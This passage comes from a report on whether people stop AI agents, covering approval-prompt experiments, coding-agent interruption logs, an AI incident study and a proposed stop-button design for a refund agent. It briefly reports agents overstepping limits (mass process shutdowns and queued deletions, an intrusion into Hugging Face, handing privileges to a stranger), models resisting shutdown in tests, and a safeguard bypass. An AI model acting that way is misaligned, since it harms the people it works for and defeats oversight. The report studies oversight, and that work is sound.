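| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little protection as a second check after the classifier. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands that it let through, so adding them would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89% to 89.6%.

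With this many testers, chance could plausibly move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. It is much less certain that the figure applies to people at work. The testers were not using their own codebases or working on real projects, so a destructive command threatened nothing they cared about. Some may have read the command and reasonably assumed it could do no damage in a test environment. A developer with a year's work on the machine has more reason to refuse. But people who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual, so the rate at work could be higher or lower.

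The fall during a session also has more than one possible explanation. Testers may have stopped reading the prompts after seeing many harmless ones. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, proposes the same effect as a hypothesis for others to test. But Anthropic doesn't report whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random. If the vendor didn't, the testers who saw the command late may have been those who clicked through prompts fastest.

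Anthropic published the results a week before it began making auto mode the default, and it had an interest in the classifier doing well. That is no reason to doubt the counts, but Anthropic also designed the prompts that people approved readily. The experiment compares the classifier with people using one interface, and a clearer prompt might have narrowed the gap.

The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a useless classifier that blocked everything would score 100% on dangerous commands. Anthropic's earlier account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, partly fills this gap. In tests on real actions, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones and missed 17% of 52 that had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic accepts that auto mode may be worse for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes.

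### Why other people refused more often

People can do much better than 13.6% under other conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of these 7 actions.

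Their prompts described each action in ordinary language, including the amount or the recipient. There were only 18 prompts, and more than a third should have been refused, whereas Anthropic's testers each saw one dangerous command in a whole session. If reading a prompt properly takes ten seconds and 7 prompts in 18 are bad, a careful reader finds a bad one about every 26 seconds. If 1 in 1,000 is bad, the same reader needs nearly three hours to find one. It is dangerous to stop reading in the second case, but understandable.

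The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most. Yan's participants may also have approved some actions because they liked them. Most were happy for the assistant to call the airport and confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to. They blocked 68% of the other actions.

Giving people more say over the rules did not help. Another 35 participants first set a rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money, choosing whether the assistant could always do it, never do it or had to ask first. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions. Yan added some participants to this group after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is not fully randomised. People in every group reported a strong sense of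 control.

Reducing the number of prompts did not solve the problem either. A third group received about 10 prompts instead of 18 because a model approved the safer actions automatically. This group blocked 54% of the unrequested actions, and the prompts it did receive were still easy to approve.

### Noticing comes before courage

The 13.6% is not an estimate of how often people would stop a running agent. Refusing an approval prompt is easier than interrupting in some respects, because the prompt points the person to the action and holds it back until they answer. But another hypothesis in *From Delegation to Action Approval* is that people approve prompts casually because they intend to watch the agent and step in if it goes wrong. If so, they might interrupt more often than they refuse.

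As far as the published account shows, Anthropic's testers had no supervisor to defy or colleague to offend, so they had little reason to be afraid. Yet 86% of them approved the command. Some may not have read it, and others may not have understood it or cared.

The chance of a stop is roughly a product of three others:

chance of a stop = chance of noticing × chance of judging it a fault × chance of acting

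Suppose a call handler has a 20% chance of noticing a double refund, a 70% chance of recognising it as a fault once noticed, and a 60% chance of then stopping the agent. The handler stops the agent in about 8% of cases. If the employer removes the fear of stopping the agent, so that a handler who recognises a fault always acts, the rate rises to 14%. If the employer instead makes the double refund easier to spot, so that the chance of noticing it is 80%, the rate rises to about 34%, even with handlers still as afraid to act as before.

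Speaking-up trials can overlook whether people noticed the mistake, because researchers tend to assume that everyone saw it. In a simulation with Canadian respiratory-therapy students, a doctor used the wrong gloves while inserting a line into a patient's artery, then put the line on an unsterile surface, and finally took it out of a bedside bin. Of the 34 students, 15 did not successfully challenge the doctor. Some had looked straight at the doctor during a breach but could not remember it in the discussion afterwards, although almost all understood why it was wrong once someone described it.

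Attention is limited, and the students were busy checking a ventilator. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises earlier research by Parasuraman and Manzey, who similarly attributed people's excessive reliance on automation to how they divide their attention. A call handler talking to a customer has the same difficulty.

The five reasons that the anaesthesiologists in Raemer's study gave most often for staying silent included expecting repercussions and being unsure whether there was a problem. In a contact centre, an employer could test whether handlers miss errors or notice them but don't act. It could show them a harmless fake double refund and later ask those who let it pass whether they had seen it.

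## Usage logs and incident reports from deployed AI

In an experiment, researchers know which command is dangerous because they planted it. Logs of real use show how people act when their own work is at risk, but rarely record whether a stop was warranted. Incident reports describe clearer faults, but mostly leave out the ones that someone stopped in time.

### How often people interrupt a coding agent

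Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and running software. The paper divides each session into turns. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

Users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted it in about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent run without approving any of its actions more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions.

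A typical session has about four turns, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). If a user were equally likely to interrupt at each turn, independently of the other turns, new users would interrupt 19% of four-turn sessions and experienced users 31%.

Anthropic thinks people supervise the agent differently as they gain experience. New users check each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of every action unless the user changed the setting, so part of the shift may just reflect users eventually changing it.

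Other explanations are possible. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks. Users who reach 750 sessions liked the agent enough to keep using it, and may have supervised it differently from the start.

Longer turns also give people more actions to interrupt. In the *Agentic coding* study, each prompt from a novice set off about 5 actions and each prompt from an expert about 12. If new and experienced users differed as much in actions per prompt, experienced users would interrupt a larger share of turns but a smaller share of actions (1 in 133, compared with 1 in 100 for new users). This is only a possibility, because the study rated how well people knew the task, not how long they had used the agent.

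Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. The agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so staff may have intervened less because it made fewer mistakes. As with andon pulls, it's impossible to tell from the count alone whether people let more faults through.

Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, which often leaves people little time to intervene. But the longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes the previous autumn. A user who steps away during a turn that long can't interrupt it, even if the software allows interruptions.

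### What the interruptions were for

Anthropic had its model Claude read 500,000 interruptions and a similar number of completed turns, and group the reasons. These were the common ones.

| Why the user interrupted | Share | Why the agent stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To correct the agent or supply missing technical context | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or excessive | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
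| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% | To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| The user changed the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

In most of these interruptions, the user steers the work, speeds it up or ends it because they no longer need help. A developer who sees the agent editing the wrong file presses a key, types a correction and lets it continue. The listed reasons do not include preventing harm. Interrupting the agent is an ordinary part of using the tool, as handing over a job was for the water crews.

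The listed reasons cover 68% of interruptions. Some of the rest may have been safety stops, and so may some of the corrections. A developer who tells the agent that it is connected to the wrong database is supplying missing context, but may also be preventing damage to a company's records. The log therefore can't be used to calculate a rate of safety stops. The categories also depend on Claude's reading of each session, which Anthropic's staff could only partly check because of privacy limits.

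The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones.

These pauses can prevent mistakes that nobody is watching for, but only if the agent detects that it is unsure. A refund agent following a faulty instruction might process the second payment as confidently as the first. Anthropic accepts that Claude may pause at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

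### Approved prompts and rejected plans

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. The company's engineers call it "approval fatigue" when people see so many prompts that they stop paying close attention.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are inattentive. If one action in a thousand were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all actions. Real users refuse about 30 in a thousand, but those 30 may not include the harmful one. Checking this requires knowing which actions were harmful. Anthropic knew this in a test where it planted dangerous commands for 1,053 testers, who refused 13.6% of those commands.

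The gap could exist because a plan comes before the work, when changing course is easy, and concerns what the user wants, while a prompt often concerns a technical step in the middle of the job. In the *Agentic coding* study, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Someone who approves a command may be checking a choice they had already left to the agent.

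The two rejection rates also measure different things. Users may reject a plan just because they want a better one, so the 39% is not the share of dangerous plans that people catch. But it shows that the same users are quite willing to refuse the agent, so timidity is a poor explanation for the 97%.

Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. The 97% figure excludes actions for which the user had already turned off the prompt.

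Anthropic also had a model grade the damage done in real sessions from May and June 2026. All of the sessions had been flagged by Anthropic's safety systems and came from accounts that had agreed to share data. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live company database. The figure was 2.4% among flagged sessions in which auto mode's classifier screened the actions.

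The first figure is good evidence that harmful actions get past approval prompts outside experiments. The comparison is weaker evidence for auto mode, because users chose their own settings and the safety systems may have flagged different kinds of session under each setting.

### A developer's own agent and an employer's agent

A developer who uses Claude Code usually sets the task, watches the result and decides what counts as a mistake. Interrupting it halts only the developer's own work, which they can restart by typing a sentence, and they don't have to explain the interruption to a supervisor. By contrast, a call handler who works alongside an AI refund agent didn't write its instructions, and stopping it may add to colleagues' workload.

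Under the earlier decision rule, a call handler who expected a penalty for a false stop waited until a fault was 55% likely. If a developer faces no penalty and pressing a key is a tenth as much trouble as the call handler's stop, the developer would interrupt an agent once a fault was 1% likely. The same person could therefore interrupt an agent freely at home but hesitate to stop one at work.

This makes the 9% a poor target for an employer. Suppose a refund agent handles 20,000 refunds a month, each counted as one turn. At 9%, staff would interrupt it 1,800 times. If a contact centre recorded only 12 stops, that wouldn't mean its staff were 150 times less vigilant, because the developers' figure includes every change of mind.

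The effect of giving up on an agent also depends on how the agent starts. In the *Agentic coding* study, novices abandoned 19% of sessions that ran into trouble, meaning that the sessions failed without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. When a developer walks away from an interactive session, the agent eventually finishes its turn and waits, but a refund agent that starts automatically will take the next case even if its handler has given up and stopped watching.

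The same study defined expertise as knowledge of the task rather than skill at programming, and found that people in other occupations succeeded almost as often as software workers when producing code. Similarly, a call handler who knows the refund rules well may be good at spotting an agent's wrong refund. But the developers in the study could tell the agent what was wrong and have it try again, which many call handlers can't do.

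Software is also unusually easy to check, because a developer can run a program before releasing it. Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Almost half were in software engineering, and no other use, including customer service, made up more than a few per cent. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Most evidence from these logs concerns work in which someone can undo a mistake.

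People seemed to be less involved in harder tasks. Anthropic estimated that a person had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

### What ended the incidents in a public database

The broadest evidence on AI systems beyond coding comes from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of cases in which an AI system reportedly caused harm or nearly did. Perez studied 1,400 of its incidents and excluded 187 in which the AI was incidental. In 972 of the remaining 1,213 (80%), Perez found no stop of any kind, meaning that the system kept running or the harm ran its course.

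Perez sorted the other 241 incidents by what stopped the system.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A decision by a company or other private body | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a government agency | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| A technical stop built into the system | 32 | 13% |

In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day because of its racist and antisemitic output. Courts usually took longer to act. Australia's "robodebt" system sent people false debt notices, and by the time a court set aside one of the debts in 2019, the government had stopped using the method that produced it.

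Stop buttons could still be useful despite the small number of built-in stops. Many of the systems may have had no stop button, and an effective one can prevent an incident from ever reaching the database. The categories also record what finally stopped the system, not who first noticed the problem.

Perez also asked whether anyone could have stopped the system in the 972 incidents where nobody did. In 340, a way to stop it was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a way to stop it was possible but not in place, because nobody had built the necessary technology or nobody had the legal authority to require its use. Perez found no incident in which stopping the system would have been impossible in principle.

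Perez counted a stop as available if anyone could have used it, including the developer or a regulator, so the 340 are not all cases of frontline staff failing to act. For example, Perez would include an incident in which a call handler had no stop button but the handler's employer could have shut the system down.

Of the 632 cases with no way to stop the system, 506 lacked the legal authority and 126 lacked the technology. COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, illustrates the larger group. American courts used it for years despite evidence of racial bias. Switching it off would have been easy, but no institution had a process for suspending it.

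Agentic systems showed the reverse pattern. Technology was missing in 30 of 35 incidents involving them, so giving people more authority would have achieved little by itself.

Agentic systems were nonetheless the most likely to be stopped by somebody or something, at 32%, compared with 23% for systems that assist a human decision and 18% for the rest. Perez doesn't know whether this is because people are warier of autonomous machines or because those machines are more dangerous.

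The 32% comes from only 120 incidents, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 40%, allowing only for chance. It is also weak evidence about office software, because Perez's definition of an agentic system includes driverless cars and patrolling robots, and 81 of the 120 incidents involved physical harm. Office errors can be harder for bystanders to notice than a robot colliding with a child. A wrong refund, for example, may be visible only to the person who opens the account.

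### How reliable is the incident study?

Perez had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify every incident separately. For each incident, both models read the database's summary and up to eight news reports. Perez had set aside 80 incidents to develop the models' instructions, and later settled disagreements between the models using both personal judgement and fixed rules.

The two models agreed on whether to keep an incident in 91% of cases, on what stopped the system in 80%, and on whether a stop had been feasible in 60%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and runs from 0 (chance level) to 1 (perfect agreement), was 0.46 for what stopped the system and 0.32 for feasibility. The correction is large here because most incidents fall into one category, "no stop", but 0.32 is still low.

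The models could also agree on a wrong answer. Perez checked 24 difficult cases on which they agreed and changed the answer in 5.

The finding that most incidents had no stop is robust to how the incidents were classified. Among the 677 incidents that both models classified identically throughout, 83% had no stop. When Perez settled the disputed cases the other way, the overall figure rose from 80% to 86%.

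The split between 340 unused stops and 632 absent ones is much less certain. The models classified 273 of the 972 incidents differently on this point. If a company could have switched off its own system but had no legal duty to do so, one reader might call the stop available and another might call it absent. Where no other rule applied, Perez counted such cases as available but unused, which worked against the article's argument that stops are usually missing. The true number of unused stops may therefore be below 340.

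The large share of cases attributed to missing legal authority also depends on how deepfakes and similar material spread through online platforms are classified. Perez's instructions classified these harms as legal gaps, on the grounds that the main thing missing was a duty to remove the material. Each model cited this rule in almost two-thirds of the 506 cases. Someone who thinks the main difficulty is detecting the material would classify many of these cases as technical gaps.

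Some cases are hard to classify under the definition of a stop. In 2016, a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall, and the mall took its robots out of service within days. Perez didn't count this as a stop because the harm was already complete, but did count Uber's 2018 suspension of its driverless-car tests, even though it followed the death of a pedestrian.

The biggest problem is that some kinds of incident are more likely to reach the database than others. Perez notes that it favours recent and highly visible harms, with half of its incidents dating from 2024 or later. The database accepts near misses, but people seldom publicise a fault they caught before it did harm.

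Anthropic describes one such fault, in which Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of running software during a long session at the company. It also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. The auto mode classifier flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic had a reason to publicise the incident because it was promoting auto mode, whereas an employer has no similar reason to report that a call handler stopped a refund agent after one wrong payment.

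The share of publicly reported AI failures without a stop is 80%. It would fall to 50% if there had been 731 more incidents that people stopped and never reported. Nobody knows how many such incidents there were, so the 80% can't be used to estimate how often people use their authority to stop AI agents.

### Staff who disagreed with an algorithm

Statistics on what ended an incident leave out most of what happened beforehand. Employees of naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth Group, described in detail what happened when they tried to depart from an algorithm. The company helps decide how long insurers pay for older patients' rehabilitation after a hospital stay. Its algorithm, nH Predict, compares each patient with records of six million others and predicts a discharge date. The algorithm takes no action itself, so it is not an agent, but staff who thought it was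 wrong faced a similar choice between intervening and letting the process continue.

Ross and Herman (2023), reporters for the health news site STAT, drew on internal documents and interviews with former employees. The case managers who handled patients' records were the first in the company to see the problem. In 2021, some complained in internal messages that the company was cutting off payment for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics.

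The case managers could recommend more care, but a physician reviewer made the final decision. One supervisor told them that a reviewer who kept overruling them "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". Staff could object, but no one had to consider their objections. Some also didn't know what later happened to the patients, so they couldn't easily show that the algorithm had been wrong.

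Other pressures discouraged case managers from objecting at all. Supervisors questioned employees who repeatedly tried to extend care and asked whether they needed retraining. In 2022, the company told case managers to keep stays within 3% of the length the algorithm predicted, and in 2023 it tightened the target to 1%, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database.

A single justified exception can make a case manager miss such a target. Suppose it applies to the total for 50 patients, each with a predicted stay of 20 days. The predicted total is 1,000 days, so a 1% target allows 10 extra days. Ross and Herman describe a patient who needed drip treatment for 16 days beyond the predicted discharge date. One such patient would put the case manager over the target, even if the algorithm was right about the other 49.

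Former employees told Ross and Herman that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, a former case manager, said the company fired her for failing to meet performance goals. According to the archived press report, she had also fallen behind on paperwork, so the target may not have been the only reason.

naviHealth denies that it uses the algorithm to decide coverage. It describes the tool as a guide for families and care providers, and says its decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the patient's insurance plan. Some former employees also found the predictions useful and objected only to how managers applied them.

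The staff's complaints don't appear to have ended the practice. Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, and their *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the algorithm's projections. *Your Denial Doesn’t Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026) reports that a federal judge ordered UnitedHealth in March 2026 to hand over documents about nH Predict. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that the company was still fighting the case in late September.

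Patients had the right to appeal the denials but seldom did. Potter reports a claim in the lawsuit that only about 0.2% of patients appealed and that about 90% of those appeals succeeded. If so, 10,000 denials would produce 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and the 9,980 denials that weren't appealed would stand without outside review. The algorithm's error rate could be lower than 90%, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal.

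### When the person who sees the problem doesn't control the system

In 2022, a San Francisco police officer pulled over a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise. The officer had the legal authority to stop the car but no way to control it, and it pulled away while the officer was still dealing with it. According to Perez, a technical stop built into the car ended the incident.

The officer in the street couldn't reliably hold one car, and fear of a supervisor or of being wrong seems to have played no part in this. California could halt the whole service, and the following year it suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless taxis after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian.

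The US government had authority over two AI models in June 2026 but lacked a precise way to use it. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations. The government learned of a way to bypass the safeguards, and three days after Fable's release it ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals. Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, but complied. It couldn't sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

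The stop therefore affected many more people than the order required. Anthropic then trained a classifier to block the bypass and restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July.

During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's security team and its own software agents detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its agents four days later.

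## How to design a stop right that frontline staff will use

The naviHealth case managers and the police officer who pulled over the Cruise taxi could see a problem but could not control the system. An employer can avoid this with its own AI agent, because the employer decides who gets a stop button and what happens after somebody presses it.

Suppose a refund agent handles 5,000 cases a day alongside 40 call handlers. The handlers work in five teams of eight, each with a team leader. Lean Blog's *What Is an Andon Cord?* reports roughly the same ratio at a Toyota plant in Japan. The agent's cases are split evenly into five queues, one beside each team. The agent runs ten hours a day, so each queue receives 100 cases an hour.

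The table specifies a stop right for this contact centre and shows the kind of evidence behind each element. "Measured behaviour" means that researchers counted what people did. "Argument alone" covers rules that rest on reasoning, or on laws and agreements whose effects nobody has measured. Most of the evidence comes from outside contact centres.

| Element | Rule for the refund agent | Evidence |
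|---|---|---|
| Small pause open to everyone | Any handler can pause the team's own queue | Argument alone |
| Wider stops held by fewer people | Duty managers can pause all five queues; administrators can shut down every copy | Argument alone |
| One action, no reason demanded | One button on the refund screen; any explanation comes later | Measured behaviour on effort; field studies on giving reasons |
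| Named responder and time limit | The team leader answers within two minutes and decides within ten | Surveys and field studies |
| Handover | Handlers can pass waiting cases to a person | Field study |
| Independent restart | Someone with no target for refund volume settles any dispute | Argument alone |
| No penalty for a good-faith false stop | No loss of pay, shifts or standing | Surveys and field studies |
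| Lost output | Paused time does not count against the handler or the team | Field study and former employees' accounts |
| Contractors | Agency staff have the same button and protection | Argument alone |
| Practice drills | Everyone presses the button in a short drill each quarter | Measured behaviour, with mixed results |
| Reply | Everyone who stops the agent hears the outcome within a working day | Surveys; measured behaviour, from a weak comparison |

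### A small pause for everyone

A handler's button should pause one queue and leave the other four running. *Distributed Kill Switch*, an unsigned wiki page on managing AI agents, proposes giving more people authority over smaller stops and reserving the largest for a council. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly recommends that developers build graduated controls, from slowing an agent down to shutting it down completely.

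The reason for limiting the handler's button is the cost of a mistake. If each of the 40 handlers makes a false stop with probability 0.5% a shift, and they act independently, the chance of at least one in a day is

1 − 0.995^40 = 18%

False stops would average one every five working days, or 60 in a 300-day working year. Suppose a ten-minute pause costs £15 in staff time and apologies. A company-wide halt lasts three hours, because an administrator has to check and restart each workflow, and staff process the waiting refunds by hand at £3 each.

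| | Ten-minute pause in one queue | Three-hour company-wide halt |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds held up | 17 | 1,500 |
| Cost of one false stop | £15 | £4,500 |
| Cost of 60 false stops a year | £900 | £270,000 |

Suppose a fault doubles one refund in 20 in a single queue, and the average refund is £30, so the company loses £1,500 a day. If a stop would prevent that loss, then under the earlier decision rule the employer should want a pause once a fault is 1% likely (£15 ÷ £1,500). The company-wide halt costs more than a full day of the fault, so it would be a mistake even if the handler were certain there was a fault.

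A fault in the agent's shared instructions could affect all five queues and cost the employer £7,500 a day. The company-wide halt would be worthwhile once such a fault was 60% likely, but a handler who sees one queue can't tell how far the fault has spread. The employer could therefore have the software pause all five queues for ten minutes if two teams pause theirs within ten minutes of each other. At the assumed rate, false stops would occur in two or more queues on about 1.4% of days, and rarely within ten minutes of each other. They would coincide more often if an unusual but legitimate event, such as a product recall, misled several teams at once.

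The administrator still needs a way to reach every copy. Fortune (2026) describes one such product, ServiceNow's AI Control Tower. It catalogues a company's agents, including those running on other firms' services, and has what ServiceNow's chief executive calls "the kill switch". A central tool like this can't replace the handler's button, because the administrator may not know that anything is wrong.

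### One action, with no reason demanded

The handler should be able to pause the queue with one press, without choosing from a menu or filling in a form. In an earlier experiment, people checking an AI system's labels corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took more effort. The gas workers' focus groups also named having to explain a stop as an obstacle. The log can record the time, the handler and the open account automatically. Once the queue has stopped, the team leader can ask what happened.

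The best evidence that staff will keep using a simple button comes from email security. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) studied a large company that gave about 21,000 employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. Reporting did not decline over 15 months. The study did not compare the button with a slower method, so it can't show how much the button's simplicity helped. Reporting an email also doesn't interrupt anyone else's work, whereas stopping an AI agent might.

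The button should act on the program that runs the agent, rather than send the agent a message. *Distributed Kill Switch* suggests that staff could stop a chat-based agent by typing an agreed phrase, but Perez describes two problems with relying on the agent to obey. One agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had copied the owner's display name. In separate tests, most models became more likely to resist shutdown when researchers moved the instruction to allow it into the model's standing instructions. The handler's login should establish who pressed the button, and the pause should not depend on the agent's cooperation.

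The button also has to be easy to see. According to Perez, Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranks. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator. In the contact centre, the screen should show the customer's recent refunds beside the button, so that staff can easily notice a double refund.

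### The first ten minutes

When a handler presses the button, the screen should confirm that the queue has stopped and show who is coming. Perez gives a second example of what can happen without this confirmation. In 2023, ten years after the smoke alarm at Holland Park, passengers at Clapham Common station in London again activated an alarm and saw too little response, and about 100 of them got themselves off the train. Investigators thought a failure to apply the lessons of Holland Park might have contributed.

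If the team leader doesn't answer within two minutes, the call passes to the duty manager and the queue stays paused. If the pause expired instead, a busy team leader could restart a faulty agent by doing nothing. Railways dealt with the same problem. Perez quotes an 1898 rule book under which a driver who ran over a detonator, a small warning charge on the rail, had to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal.

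The team leader and the handler then look at the account together and release the queue if they find a harmless explanation. The team leader should check the payment record before accepting a familiar explanation. At DuPont's La Porte plant in Texas in 2014, operators attributed high-pressure alarms to a long-standing condensate problem, according to the investigation that Perez cites. The real cause was a toxic chemical, which killed four workers.

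Meanwhile, most of the 17 customers whose refund cases arrive over ten minutes can wait, but a handler should be able to pass an urgent case to a colleague without asking permission. Havinga and colleagues recommend handovers that workers can arrange themselves, as the water crews did.

The employer has to provide enough people for this to work. If a manual refund takes six minutes, 17 cases need 102 minutes of work, or about 13 minutes from each of eight handlers. An hour's pause leaves 100 cases, or ten hours of work, which is more than a team that is also answering calls could handle. The duty manager therefore needs a reserve group for longer pauses, such as trained staff from another department.

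Handlers should not have to repair the agent's past mistakes either. If they had to apologise to customers after each stop, they would have a reason not to press the button. The *Singapore Consensus* makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for reversing its effects when necessary. Here, that would usually be the team that operates the agent, perhaps with its software supplier.

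### Who restarts the agent

The person who most wants the queue to move may be the wrong person to judge whether restarting the agent is safe. A ten-minute pause takes up 1.7% of the working day for a team leader with a daily target of 1,000 refunds. The team leader may release the queue if the handler agrees that nothing is wrong. If they disagree, someone from the quality department should decide, because their targets do not depend on refund volume.

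Trade unions have negotiated similar rules for dangerous work. United Steelworkers' *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (2022), a guide for local unions, quotes an agreement at Chevron Phillips Chemical under which stopped work resumes only after the affected staff reach a consensus. The guide also recommends arbitration when the two sides can't agree. Arbitration would be too slow for a refund queue, but the employer could use a similar panel to review disputed restarts afterwards.

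After a real fault, the agent should return to service only when someone has shown that the correction works. Perez gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the US aviation regulator grounded in 2019 after two crashes. The regulator required specified corrections to every aircraft before it flew again, and set no date for its return. If an agent issued a double refund, the operating team would find the cause, rerun the test cases that had failed, and check that no old task was still queued to issue another payment.

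### Protecting the person who stops it

The right should protect anyone who honestly thought something might be wrong. The United Steelworkers' guide reproduces a 2021 agreement at the Delaware City refinery that protects workers' pay, seniority and benefits when they stop work, even if the hazard turns out not to exist. An employer that adopts the same wording could still discipline a handler who pauses the queue just to get a rest.

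Such a promise may change behaviour only a little, because most pilots who continued unstable approaches already expected their company to support a go-around. It should help more in a workplace where people have seen a colleague suffer for stopping work. Team leaders may also help by inviting people to speak up, since medical students challenged a surgeon much more often when the surgeon had told them their opinion was important.

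The policy should also avoid shifting blame to staff. United Steelworkers warn that many company policies give workers the "authority, responsibility, and obligation" to stop unsafe work. Havinga and colleagues add that some employers require workers to sign a pledge to stop unsafe work. The refund policy should give handlers a right to stop the agent, not a duty, and protect those who honestly miss an error.

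Staff also need protection from missing their performance targets because they stopped an agent. At naviHealth, one justified exception could put a case manager over the limit, whereas nobody expected the water crews to finish every job they were assigned. The contact centre should subtract paused time and manual refunds from the targets of both the handler and the team leader. It can count the lost output against the team that operates the agent, which gives that team a reason to fix recurring faults. That team would also have a reason to discourage stops, so it should not manage the handlers.

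Contractors need the same terms as employees. If 15 of the 40 handlers work for an agency and have no button, more than a third of the staff can see an error but can't stop it. The evidence from Norway does not show that contractors feel less free to speak than other offshore workers, so the argument for including them is that they can see errors too. The United Steelworkers union wants contractors' employees to receive both the authority and the training. The company's contract with the agency must also exclude paused time from any performance penalty, or the agency may punish its workers for pauses that the company has promised to protect.

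### Practice and replies

Handlers should practise on a test queue by spotting a wrong refund, pressing the button and telling the team leader what they saw. Practice and feedback changed the college students' behaviour, but a single workshop had no detectable effect on experienced doctors. Short, repeated drills are therefore probably better than one training day. United Steelworkers recommend training before new employees start work and at least once a year. Quarterly drills would give handlers more practice, though no study shows that three months is the right interval.

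Team leaders and administrators should take part in drills too. A drill can reveal that the duty manager's phone number is out of date or that the agent keeps paying refunds for a minute after the screen shows it has stopped.

Everyone who stops the agent should learn what the team found and changed. This counters the belief, common in the RAD Group's survey, that stepping in makes no difference. After a false stop, the team can explain why the refund was correct, which helps the handler judge the next one. Lean Blog warns that responding quickly to the same problem every day doesn't solve the underlying problem, so the team should also say when a repair is due.

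Lain and colleagues found that employees who received confirmation of a correct report later reported more emails than those who heard back only about mistakes. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because only employees who had reported at least one malicious or simulated email could be in the first group, and people who report often are more likely to have done so.

### Measuring use with planted errors

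An employer can estimate the usage rate by auditing a random sample of cases, or by planting errors and counting how many lead to a stop.

Lain and colleagues did this by sending simulated phishing emails to 14,773 employees during their ordinary work. Frequent computer users reported 22% of the emails, and infrequent users reported 10%. Employees who spent their days on repetitive tasks in specialised software reported only 7.6%.

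Call handlers probably have most in common with the last group, so a low first result would not be surprising. Even that rate could be enough to stop the agent when a fault is widespread. If 30 handlers each saw the fault and each had an independent 7.6% chance of stopping the agent, there would be a 91% chance that at least one of them did. A fault that only one handler sees would usually continue.

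For the refund agent, a test could work as follows:

1. The quality department creates 20 fictional customers, each with an error that a handler could recognise from the screen or the call. The payments stay inside a test system.
2. Test callers ring at random times over three months, so that the errors reach different handlers, teams and shifts.
3. The department counts a success if the handler pauses the queue within ten minutes of opening the account.
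4. If the handler pauses it, the screen immediately explains that the error was a test, thanks the handler and releases the queue.
5. If not, someone later asks whether the handler noticed the error, without recording a name.

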